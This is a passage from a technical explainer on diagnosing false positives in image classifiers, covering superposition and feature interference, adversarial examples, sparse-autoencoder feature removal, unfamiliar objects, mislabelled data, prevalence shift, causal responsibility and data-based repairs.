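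Deleting the largest weight therefore leaves an association of 0.15 and disturbs every other feature that uses the first neuron. A more precise edit subtracts 0.30 times the direction for dots from the weights, which changes them to (0.15, 0.05, −0.25, 0.05). The table compares the two edits.

| Feature | Direction | Effect on bib logit | After deleting the largest weight | After subtracting the dots direction |
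|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Neckline | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wheels | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

The second edit doesn't change the effects of necklines and wheels because their directions are at right angles to the one for dots. But four neurons can have at most four directions at right angles to one another. If the network also stores stripes as (1, 0, 0, 0), that direction overlaps with the one for dots, and the same edit reduces the effect of stripes from 0.30 to 0.15.

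### More features than dimensions

Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in small networks whose features they knew exactly. Each network received a list of feature values x, compressed it into a shorter list h, and tried to restore the original:

h = Wx, and restored x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

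The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

The number of features the network stored, out of five, in its two dimensions depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were always active, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

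The pentagon's geometry shows why this works and how it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have an overlap (the sum of the products of their matching entries) of 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, with an overlap of −0.81. If one feature is active at 1, the readings are 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two features. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings and ReLU removes the negative ones, so only the active feature remains, reduced from 1 to 0.69.

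If the features on either side of a third are both active at 1, the one between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, although it is absent. Each of the two active features reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below 0, so the network misses both. This adds little to the network's average error because any two particular features occur together only 1% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues found that without the ReLU, storing an extra feature never removed more error than it caused. They also tested networks with a ReLU on the compressed layer, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every stored feature had its own neuron when features were active at least half of the time. As features became rarer, they began to share neurons, and when they were active less than about 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. At frequencies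 in between, the same network contained both single-feature neurons and shared ones. An investigator may therefore find a neuron that detects only wheels but none that detects only dots.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, but some overlap is unavoidable. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out that ResNet-18 calculates 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers, so its category directions can't all be at right angles. The ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues examined has 2,048 neurons before its last layer. That is enough for 1,000 category directions at right angles, but not necessarily for all the textures, parts and backgrounds it also stores.

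A stored feature is useful only if later layers can recover its value. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, therefore measures superposition by the number of features that can be read back per dimension. That number depends on how the features are read. For some families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more neurons to compute the answers than to store them.

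### How other features add up to a false trace

The size of the error follows from how features combine. If feature i has activation a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, the layer's activations are the sum

h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + …

A later neuron reads feature j by multiplying h by v_j, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Because v_j · v_j = 1, this gives

reading of j = a_j + sum over all other features i of a_i × (v_i · v_j)

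The second part is interference, the false signal for feature j that other features produce when their directions overlap with v_j. Suppose that j is absent and two other features are active at 0.3, each with an overlap of 0.1. They add 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the reading. A bias of −0.2 lowers it to −0.14, which ReLU turns into 0. Seven such features add 0.21, which is enough to make the output positive, and twenty add 0.6, which leaves 0.4 after the bias.

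The network could use a stronger bias, but it would then miss weak activations of the real feature. A bias of −0.2 already hides any activation below 0.2.

Real overlaps are both positive and negative, so much of the interference cancels. If each of the twenty overlaps were equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, the total would exceed 0.2 only about 6% of the time. A list of overlaps also says nothing about which features occur together. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) propose a measure that takes this into account:

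effective interference = overlap × share of inputs in which both features are active × average product of their activations in those inputs

Two features with an overlap of 0.5 that never occur together have an effective interference of 0. Two with an overlap of 0.1 have an effective interference of 0.01 if they occur together in 40% of inputs with an average product of 0.25, and the same if they occur together in 1% of inputs with an average product of 10. The second case carries a greater risk of false positives because the interference, when it occurs, is large enough to get past a bias. Costa and Tolooshams recommend looking at the three factors separately and note that even a high total does not by itself show harm.

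### How interference differs from a spurious feature

A category's logit is also a reading, with the category's weights in place of v_j. The 0.30 for dots is the overlap between the direction for dots and the bib weights, but the number alone isn't enough to tell where that overlap came from. If many training pictures showed dotted bibs, the update rule pushed the bib weights towards the direction for dots, and dots are a spurious feature.

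Interference can occur even if the network has never seen a dotted bib. The network may have had no free direction left for dots, so it stored them in a direction close to that of something bibs do have, such as a printed pattern.

Interference and spurious features also respond differently to training. If interference made the network detect bibs in pictures of dotted mugs, and the training set contained such pictures, training would lower the bib weights along the direction for dots with each error. Interference is therefore most likely to persist in combinations of features that training rarely or never included, while a spurious feature comes from combinations that training did include.

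The investigator has to go back to the training images to distinguish links that reflect the data from links caused by interference. If dots are no more common on bibs than in other categories, interference becomes more plausible. Looking at more of the weights does not help much, since they contain both kinds of link. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference a central obstacle to understanding how a network works in general, rather than how it handled one input.

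### Adversarial examples as evidence of interference

The best evidence that interference can cause classification errors comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Interference could explain how they work. In an ordinary picture, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, but an attacker can strengthen the features with positive overlaps and weaken those with negative ones. Each change is tiny, but they all add to the same reading.

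Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that as superposition increased, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection in both directions, using toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, an arrangement in which ReLU removes most of the interference. In the other direction, adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, reduced superposition. Networks trained without it had about twice as much interference on average.

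The second result is more convincing because adversarial training changes the amount of superposition while the data stay the same, whereas making features rarer also changes the data on which the networks are tested.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, and could measure it only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but networks whose activations varied in fewer ways might also be easier to reconstruct.

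In the last block of layers, the average number of active autoencoder features rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for images altered by a strong attack that works in many small steps. A weaker, single-step attack left the average almost unchanged, at 128. Interference would produce a rise like the one under the strong attack, but so would an attack that added many faint patterns to the image, each of which the network detected correctly.

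Stevinson and colleagues made more specific predictions. They built an artificial task in which each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. To make class k overtake class j, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

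v_i · (w_k − w_j)

where v_i is the direction that stores evidence for class i, and w_k and w_j are the weights for the two competing classes. Suppose evidence for a crab has an overlap of 0.3 with "urchin" and −0.2 with "starfish". One unit of crab evidence then closes the gap between the two by 0.5, so the attack adds crab evidence although it aims for an urchin.

A standard search method found attacks that closely matched the predicted ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. On its own, this is weak evidence for interference, because a close match was almost guaranteed. The search follows the gradient, and in a linear network like this one, the gradient for a pair of classes is the predicted direction.

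Their control experiments are better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts at each attack strength produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the network's evidence for that class.

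Stevinson and colleagues also tested whether attacks designed for one network worked on another. When the evidence for different classes varied independently in the training data, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the classes so that their evidence appeared together made the arrangements more alike and raised the rate to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

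The test on real images used vision transformers with a narrow layer before the logits. An attack that changed a classification from truck to car also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit, as expected from the overlaps between the category weights. Over many attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for ten categories, but that network was only 59% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16, so overlap between categories explained little about attacks on the more realistic network.

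The correlation could be high without a narrow layer if weight decay was strong. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of directions along which the activations varied fell from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay had reduced the rare spurious associations in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so increasing it could weaken one source of error while strengthening another.

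Some of these overlaps arise because categories are similar, rather than by accident from limited space. Networks with different starting weights each placed similar categories, such as cats and dogs, close together. An overlap that recurs in several retrained networks could therefore still be interference rather than a spurious association.

### Patterns in the data or crowded storage

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had given a different explanation. Images contain patterns that are too faint for people to see but still predict the category. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features, because a small change to the image can reverse what they indicate. A network trained only to be accurate uses them like any other evidence, and an attack works by changing them.

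The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another category, then relabelled it with that category. A dog altered to be classified as a cat still looked like a dog but was now labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The new networks scored 63.3% when the wrong category was chosen at random, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

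Some of that accuracy may come from traces of visible features that the alterations added. In a second version, each original category was paired with one fixed wrong category, so relying on the visible features would consistently give the wrong answer. The networks still reached 43.7% accuracy, which is hard to explain unless the alterations contained patterns that also occur in real images of the wrong category.

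Gorton and Lewis reply that interference could produce the same result. If an attack works by slightly activating many useful features, a network trained on attacked images could learn something about those features. This experiment alone therefore can't distinguish between the explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from such patterns alone, which should be possible if they are as useful as natural features.

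Both mechanisms may exist. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that in 2019 Nakkiran constructed attacks that did not transfer between networks and from which new networks learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights, and distinguishes them from attacks that use non-robust features.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that the two explanations describe the same process at different levels: adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. The design made that outcome likely, though, because the attacks were roughly five times as large as the highest value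 a weak feature could take.

The explanations predict different results when the storage changes but the data stay the same. If errors come from patterns in the data, a network with room to store every feature separately should still be vulnerable, and attacks should transfer to any network that uses those patterns. If they come from interference, extra room should make the network less vulnerable, and attacks should fail on networks that arrange the same features differently. The toy experiments of Stevinson and colleagues fit the interference predictions, but their artificial data contained no non-robust features, so they could not test the data explanation. A decisive test would require controlling superposition in a real classifier without changing what it learns, and Gorton and Lewis say that no method for this exists.

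Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for such errors, but not that it is necessary. Their experiments concern deliberate attacks and do not measure how often interference causes a false positive in an ordinary photograph.

### Estimating a direction and removing it

To test whether a feature contributed to a false positive, an investigator can estimate the feature's direction, remove that direction from the activations, and see whether the logit for the wrongly predicted class falls. This is simplest just before the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations.

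If the investigator can name a feature, they can estimate its direction with a linear probe, a small linear classifier trained on the layer's activations to separate, for example, pictures of dotted objects from matching pictures of plain ones. The probe's weights form a direction, but it may be the direction of something else that differs between the two sets. The difference between the two sets' average activations gives another estimate.

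A sparse autoencoder is more useful when the investigator does not know what to look for. It turns the activations h into a long list of feature activations z, most of them 0, and then rebuilds h from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + c), and rebuilt h = Dz + d

Here E and D are weight matrices, and c and d are bias vectors. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction. Training reduces the sum of the difference between h and its reconstruction and a penalty on large values in z, which keeps most of the values in z at or near 0. Class-wise neural PCA also finds directions without named features, but unlike an autoencoder, it requires them to be at right angles to each other.

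If v is a direction of length 1, removing it means calculating

new h = h − (v · h) v

In the example with four neurons, suppose a photograph of a dotted cushion has a reading of 2 for dots and a bib logit of 0.5. Removing the dots direction lowers the logit by 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, to −0.1. With a sigmoid output, the bib probability falls from 0.62 to 0.48, so the false positive disappears at a threshold of 0.5.

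That result needs three comparisons before it means much:

- Removing a random direction by the same amount shows how far any edit of that size would lower the logit.
- Removing the direction for dots from photographs of real plain bibs shows whether it also contains evidence for bibs themselves.
- Removing the dots from the cushion in the photograph shows whether they produced the reading at all.

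The last comparison matters because of interference. In the earlier example, twenty other features gave an absent feature a reading of 0.6. Removing that feature's direction would lower the logit even though the feature was absent, so an investigator might blame dots in a picture that had none. If erasing visible dots from the photograph does not reduce the reading, the reading came from something else.

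Sharma (*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) applied a similar procedure to a ConvNeXt classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The last block of layers represents each image as a grid of 49 patches with 768 numbers each, and Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these numbers from 8,192 features. Sharma then chose eight features that looked meaningful and set them to 0 one at a time, either in the patch where the feature was strongest or in all 49, and ran the rest of the classifier. Sharma compared the resulting logits with those from suppressing a random feature and those from rebuilding the activations with no feature suppressed. In a separate test, Sharma blurred the corresponding part of the image, and blurred a random part for comparison.

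Sharma measured the logit of the correct aircraft, but someone tracing a false positive would measure the logit of the wrongly reported one and its margin over the correct answer. The features only partly matched individual aircraft parts. For example, one responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but sometimes to the engine area. Sharma also found that the information behind a prediction was often spread over several patches and features, so suppressing one feature could understate the effect of the visible part it seemed to represent.

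### How far to trust the recovered features

Recent results for language models suggest that the feature most active in the false positives is not reliably their cause. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares ways of predicting what happens when one autoencoder feature is removed. In one example, the model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that their statistical method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", whereas removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

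In cases where removal had some effect, a probe correctly predicted the direction of change, up or down, 17–35% of the time, depending on the model. Predictions from the gradient, which multiply the edit by the output's sensitivity to each activation, were right 91–97% of the time.

The probe scored worse than chance, probably in part because it used only the last word of the text. If a feature was active only at earlier words, the probe predicted no change, which could never match a rise or a fall. That problem does not arise in the last layer of an image classifier that produces one list of activations per image. The gradient of a logit there is the category's weights, so it gives the exact effect of any removal on the logit. In earlier layers the gradient is an approximation that works best for small edits, so the investigator can use it to choose candidates and then remove them to check.

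Sparse autoencoders may also fail to recover the network's real features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. One type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features per input but only 23.4% when it could use 50. An autoencoder may also split one concept over several features, or learn a specialised feature that replaces a broader one on some inputs. A feature for "dots" could then stay at 0 for a picture of a dotted cushion because a feature for dotted fabric had replaced it.

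A plausible label is no guarantee either, since autoencoders trained on networks with random weights sometimes got interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks, according to the survey. For a feature that is already known, a simpler method may work better. In a test of steering a language model towards a chosen language, directions calculated from average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for an autoencoder-based version, although the two used different layers.

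Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never perfect. If the logit falls, the cause may be detail lost in the reconstruction rather than the removal of the feature. Subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution from the original activations avoids this problem. Sharma instead used the reconstruction as a baseline, which shows the size of the distortion but doesn't remove it.

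Even a clean removal can give a false result, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024. Suppose that one neuron responds to dots but has a weight of 0 towards "bib", and another has a weight of 1 but is never active in ordinary pictures. Dots then have no effect on the bib logit. But if the estimated direction mixes the two neurons equally, as (0.71, 0.71), removing it changes the activations from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The bib logit falls by 0.5 because the edit activates a neuron that the network was not using. An investigator can catch this by checking whether dotted and plain pictures differ in both neurons. Here they differ only in the first, and removing that difference leaves the logit unchanged.

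In earlier layers, an investigator can make the opposite mistake and overlook a feature that caused the error. If two groups of neurons detect dots and a later neuron passes on whichever signal is stronger, removing either group may leave the false logit unchanged. The investigator would have to remove both at once to find that dots had caused the error.

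## Telling a learned association from other causes

If removing a feature lowers the logit, the feature contributed to the false positive, but this doesn't show that the classifier learned a false association in training. The picture might show an object unlike anything in the training set, the label might be wrong, the category might have become rarer since training, or unrelated features might be interfering with one another. These explanations predict different results when an investigator changes the picture, the label, the threshold or the network.

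### Objects that are not on the list

A classifier usually has no logit for "something else", so the last layer can score only the categories on its list. With softmax, one of them can win on weak evidence, as when a picture of a lone shell is classified as an urchin. Separate outputs can all stay below the threshold, but training on the listed categories doesn't guarantee that they will for a new kind of object. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that rejecting pictures with a low softmax probability helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of fooling images, meaningless patterns that a network classifies with confidence.

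Confidence can even grow as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for networks that use ReLU, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. In outline, the argument is:

1. As long as ReLU sets the same neurons to 0, each logit is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.
2. A network has finitely many neurons, so these on-off patterns divide all possible inputs into finitely many regions. A straight line that leaves a region never returns to it.
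3. If we multiply an input by a growing number α, it moves along a straight line and must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
4. In that region, each logit is a slope times α plus a constant. Unless the slopes are equal, the highest logit pulls further and further ahead, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose the urchin logit in the final region is 0.3α − 1 and the starfish logit is 0.1α + 1. The urchin's probability is then 50% at α = 10, 88% at α = 20 and 99.97% at α = 50, so a rule that rejects uncertain predictions would not catch this input when α is large. Separate outputs are less prone to this error, because a class's probability approaches 0 as α grows if its logit has a negative slope.

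Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so a photograph can't be scaled indefinitely. The theorem does show that a ReLU network has no built-in tendency to become less certain far from its training data. Some other designs do have this tendency, such as radial basis function networks. Their logits depend on the distance to the training examples, so an input far from all of them gets nearly the same probability for every category.

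With photographs, it matters more which familiar features the strange object has. According to the familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, methods for detecting new objects mostly respond to missing familiar features, not to new ones. A common method treats an object as new if its highest logit is low. This often works because new objects tend to activate fewer of the features with positive weights. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis tested it by blurring objects from known categories to remove familiar features. The AUC for telling known objects from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing.

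The hypothesis also predicts when such methods will miss a new object. A familiar object in the same picture keeps the maximum logit high, so the method misses the new one. A new object that closely resembles a listed one can also get a high score, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) adds that the last layer discards some evidence of novelty. If a feature doesn't help distinguish the listed categories, training may leave it with small weights, so it hardly affects any logit even when the network detects it. The method compares the features before and after the weights multiply them, and the paper reports that it outperformed earlier methods on several kinds of network.

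Detectors of unfamiliar objects still perform poorly on close lookalikes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show nothing from any ImageNet category. One of them, labelled "electric ray", shows a fish called a Denison barb. The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs as familiar, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it accepted. With EVA-02, the most accurate of the eight supervised classifiers, the best of 21 detectors accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of the hand-checked NINCO collection, and 65.0% of the new set. The photographs in the new set had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so the 65.0% figure is not typical of unfamiliar objects.

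Vision-language models did better when they could also compare each photograph with names from outside the list. With names suggested by a language model, the best model accepted about 51% of the photographs. With the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the set, it accepted 6.0%. Its features could therefore distinguish most of these objects from the listed categories when it had the correct names.

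An object may be unfamiliar to a classifier even if a detector didn't flag it. Photographing the object in several settings is more informative. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that labeled a photograph of a chinchilla, an animal that has no ImageNet category, as a hamster. If the classifier gave the same label when the chinchilla sat on a sofa or on grass, the animal itself would be the likely cause of the error.

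An empty bird feeder would pass the same test, although the classifier responds to it because of a learned association. Checking the training pictures separates the two causes. Feeders appear in many pictures labelled "hummingbird", so the classifier had the chance to link feeders with that label. If chinchillas never appear in pictures labelled "hamster", the classifier mistakes them for hamsters because the two animals look alike.

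### Wrong and incomplete labels

Some apparent false positives are correct. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so a classifier that outputs "keyboard" for a picture labelled "computer mouse" counts as wrong even if both objects are visible.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators check all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. About 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the pictures (33.3%) showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed none. Earlier studies had found more than one category in 11.0% to 21.6% of pictures. Part of the difference is in the method. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), one of those studies covered only 40% of the validation set.

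The rate also depends on how thoroughly annotators search each picture. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, then limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because annotators could recognise some tiny ones only from context. These labels also contain errors. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 pictures that the annotators had assigned to no category and found an ImageNet object in 962 of them.

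Wrong labels are much more common among a classifier's apparent errors than among pictures in general. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new annotations to check the labels of pictures that classifiers got "wrong":

| Validation pictures | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All pictures | 11.1% |
| Misclassified by one ResNet-50 | 28% |
| Misclassified by all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels | 61% |

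When many classifiers make the same mistake, an investigator should check the label before suspecting a shared spurious feature. Adding classifiers makes it more likely that at least one will get a difficult picture right, but if the label is wrong, even a correct report counts as an error. A wrong label doesn't make every report correct, however. For 71% of the pictures on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong, at least one had named an object that was there.

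Vasudevan and colleagues had five experts review all 676 apparent errors that a large vision transformer made on 20,000 validation pictures. In 298 cases, the report was correct or debatable, or the original label was at fault. The experts sorted the other 378 by cause:

- 64.0% were confusions between similar listed categories, such as two breeds of dog.
- 14.3% involved an unlisted object that resembled a listed one, like the chinchilla.
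- 13.8% were spurious correlations.
- 7.9% involved an unusual example of the correct category.

Spurious correlations therefore made up about 52 of the original 676 errors, or 8%. This probably understates their importance in everyday use, because most ImageNet pictures contain a listed object, while a picture of an empty feeder doesn't. The experts also judged the causes by looking at the pictures, without testing the classifier.

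*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes a program that sorts errors by checking for label problems first and spurious correlation last. It attributes an error to spurious correlation when the reported category often occurs with the true one. This order also makes sense for an investigator, since labels are easy to check. But a program that stops at the first match misses any second cause of the same error.

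To check a label, the investigator can ask people to list the objects in the picture without showing them the label or the classifier's prediction. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a model's predictions may have biased their annotators towards certain labels.

Wrong labels in the *training* set can cause real false positives. If pictures of empty feeders are labeled "hummingbird", the classifier can learn to associate feeders with hummingbirds and later report hummingbirds in pictures that have none. Volkov and colleagues checked only the validation set, so their rates do not measure how often this happens.

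### A rarer category or an old threshold

False reports can become more common even if the classifier scores every picture as before. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines prevalence shift as a change in how common the categories are, while the inputs within each category stay the same. If urchins become rarer, precision falls, but the false-positive rate for pictures of starfish doesn't change.

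The investigator can compare old and new false-positive rates separately for starfish, shells and empty sand. If the rate has risen within one of these groups, something other than the mix of images has changed, perhaps the camera. If only the overall rate has risen, the group with the highest rate may have become more common.

Classifiers also absorb the base rate of their training data, and we can correct for this. Let the odds of a category be b / (1 − b), where b is its base rate. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate for the old data and only the base rate has changed, then

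corrected logit = logit + log(new odds) − log(old odds)

Suppose half of the training pictures contained an urchin, but only 1% of new pictures do. Correcting for this difference adds log(1/99) − log(1), or −4.6, to each logit. A picture with a logit of 2 drops from a probability of 0.88 to 0.07, so the change in base rate could explain the false report. A picture with a logit of 6 still has a probability of 0.80 after the correction, so something else must explain its high score.

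*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) showed the problem on 30 medical image tasks. When the share of each diagnosis changed, the classifiers' predicted probabilities became less accurate, and decision rules chosen on the development data could perform poorly.

A threshold can become out of date even if the base rate stays the same. If a new camera raises every logit by 0.5, more pictures without an urchin will score above the old threshold. The investigator can use labelled pictures from the new camera to choose a new threshold, aiming for the same false-positive rate as before. If the disputed picture scores below the new threshold, the old one explains why the classifier reported an urchin.

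### A test for each cause

Interference between overlapping feature directions is the hardest cause to confirm. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measures the interference between two categories by how much their weight vectors overlap. In an ordinary classifier, the overlap could also be high because the categories look alike.

Interference adds up from many features, so it is a more plausible cause of a false positive when many small edits to the picture each lower the logit a little than when one edit removes most of it. Retraining the whole network from new random weights is a stronger test than editing the picture, because the feature directions may then overlap differently. Retraining only the last layer would leave those directions unchanged.

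The table lists a test for each cause, including the learned association itself.

| Possible cause | What to change or check | Result if this is the cause | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned association | Edit the feature out of the picture and into similar ones. Retrain from scratch without the training pictures that link it to the category. | The logit falls without the feature and rises with it. Retraining weakens the effect. | The edits don't affect the logit, or retraining makes no difference. |
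| Unfamiliar object | Photograph the object in other settings. Look for it in the category's training pictures. | The report follows the object, which is absent from those pictures. | The report follows the setting, or the object is common in those pictures. |
| Wrong or incomplete label | Ask people to list the objects without seeing the label or the report. | They list the reported object. | They agree that it is absent. |
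| Rarer category | Correct the logit for the new base rate. | The report disappears. | The report remains. |
| Threshold from other data | Choose a new threshold on current, labelled data. | The picture falls below it. | The picture stays above it. |
| Interference | Retrain on the same data from several random starts, then with a wider layer. | The error comes and goes, and is rarer with the wider layer. | The error is just as common in every network. |

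The first five tests can nearly exclude a cause, but the last can't, because interference can recur in retrained networks and a wider network may learn different features.

### A desktop computer that is not there

Vasudevan and colleagues describe a photograph that the vision transformer classified as a desktop computer. The photograph's labels were "mouse", "desk", "monitor" and "screen". Their description is detailed enough to apply some of these tests.

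A labeling error is probably not the cause. The experts used other ImageNet pictures to decide what the "desktop computer" category covers, and concluded that this picture contained no desktop computer. One could have been under the desk, but it would not be visible in the picture. An unfamiliar object is also an unlikely cause, since all four labels are ImageNet categories, although an object outside those categories would not have been labeled.

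A change in base rate is implausible too, because the photograph comes from ImageNet's own validation set, which has 50 pictures for each category. The researchers counted only the category with the highest score, so no threshold was involved. But that rule may have contributed to the error, because four correct answers had to share the probability. If each got 0.19 and "desktop computer" got 0.24, the classifier would be wrong despite giving 76% of the probability to objects in the photograph.

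This leaves a learned association or interference. The experts called the error a spurious correlation because the scene was typical of a desktop computer, which is plausible, but they did not test this by editing the picture. An investigator could remove the monitor and the mouse in turn, measure the "desktop computer" logit each time, and count how often each object appears in the training pictures for that category. If both objects are common in those pictures and removing them lowers the logit sharply, a learned association is the best explanation.

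### Joint causes and blame

Removing either the monitor or the mouse alone might stop the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor adds 1.2 to the lead of "desktop computer" over "desk", the mouse adds 0.9, and everything else subtracts 1.8. The lead is 0.3, so the classifier reports a desktop computer. Without the monitor the lead is −0.9, and without the mouse it is −0.6. As with the shell and the starfish's rings, neither object is the only cause.

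Now suppose a keyboard adds another 1.0, which raises the lead to 1.3. Removing any one of the three objects no longer stops the error, but removing any two does. An investigator who tested them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them contributed to the error.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1 / (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In one won 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The monitor and the mouse each have a responsibility of 1 in the first version of the example, and all three objects have 1/2 in the second. These numbers needn't add up to 1.

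Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given what they knew. If a developer thought there was a 10% chance that the choice of training pictures would be fully responsible for such an error, and a 90% chance that it would not contribute at all, the developer's degree of blame is 0.1. A developer who already knew about the association and released the classifier anyway has a degree of blame of 1.

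In a later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) adds that judgements about causes depend on what people consider normal. A mouse on a desk is normal, so most people would blame the classifier's weights for the error, although both the mouse and the weights were necessary.

Causes from different rows of the table can combine in the same way. A weak association might produce a false report only because someone chose the threshold for another camera. The tests for both causes would then come out positive, so the investigator should continue through the table after finding the first cause.

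## Choosing a repair and checking what else it changes

Some causes of a false positive have an obvious remedy, such as correcting a wrong label or choosing a new threshold for a new camera. A learned association is harder to remove. It comes from the training data and affects the logit through the network's features and last layer, and developers can intervene at any of these points. Repairs near the output tend to need fewer labels and less computing than repairs near the data, but they leave more of the association in place.

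### Changing the training data

The most direct repair is to add counter-examples, such as water birds on land or bird feeders without a hummingbird. If these are hard to find, developers can rebalance the images they have. In the earlier example of cows and camels, if each of the ten exceptions counts nine times, the upward and downward changes to the background weight cancel at every step, so it stays at 0. The classifier then assigns an empty meadow a 50% probability of being a cow, down from 75%.

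Balancing can't lower that figure further, because the classifier has only two answers and a meadow is evidence for neither. If a classifier instead has a separate output for each class, developers need pictures of empty meadows to teach it that a meadow alone doesn't indicate a cow.

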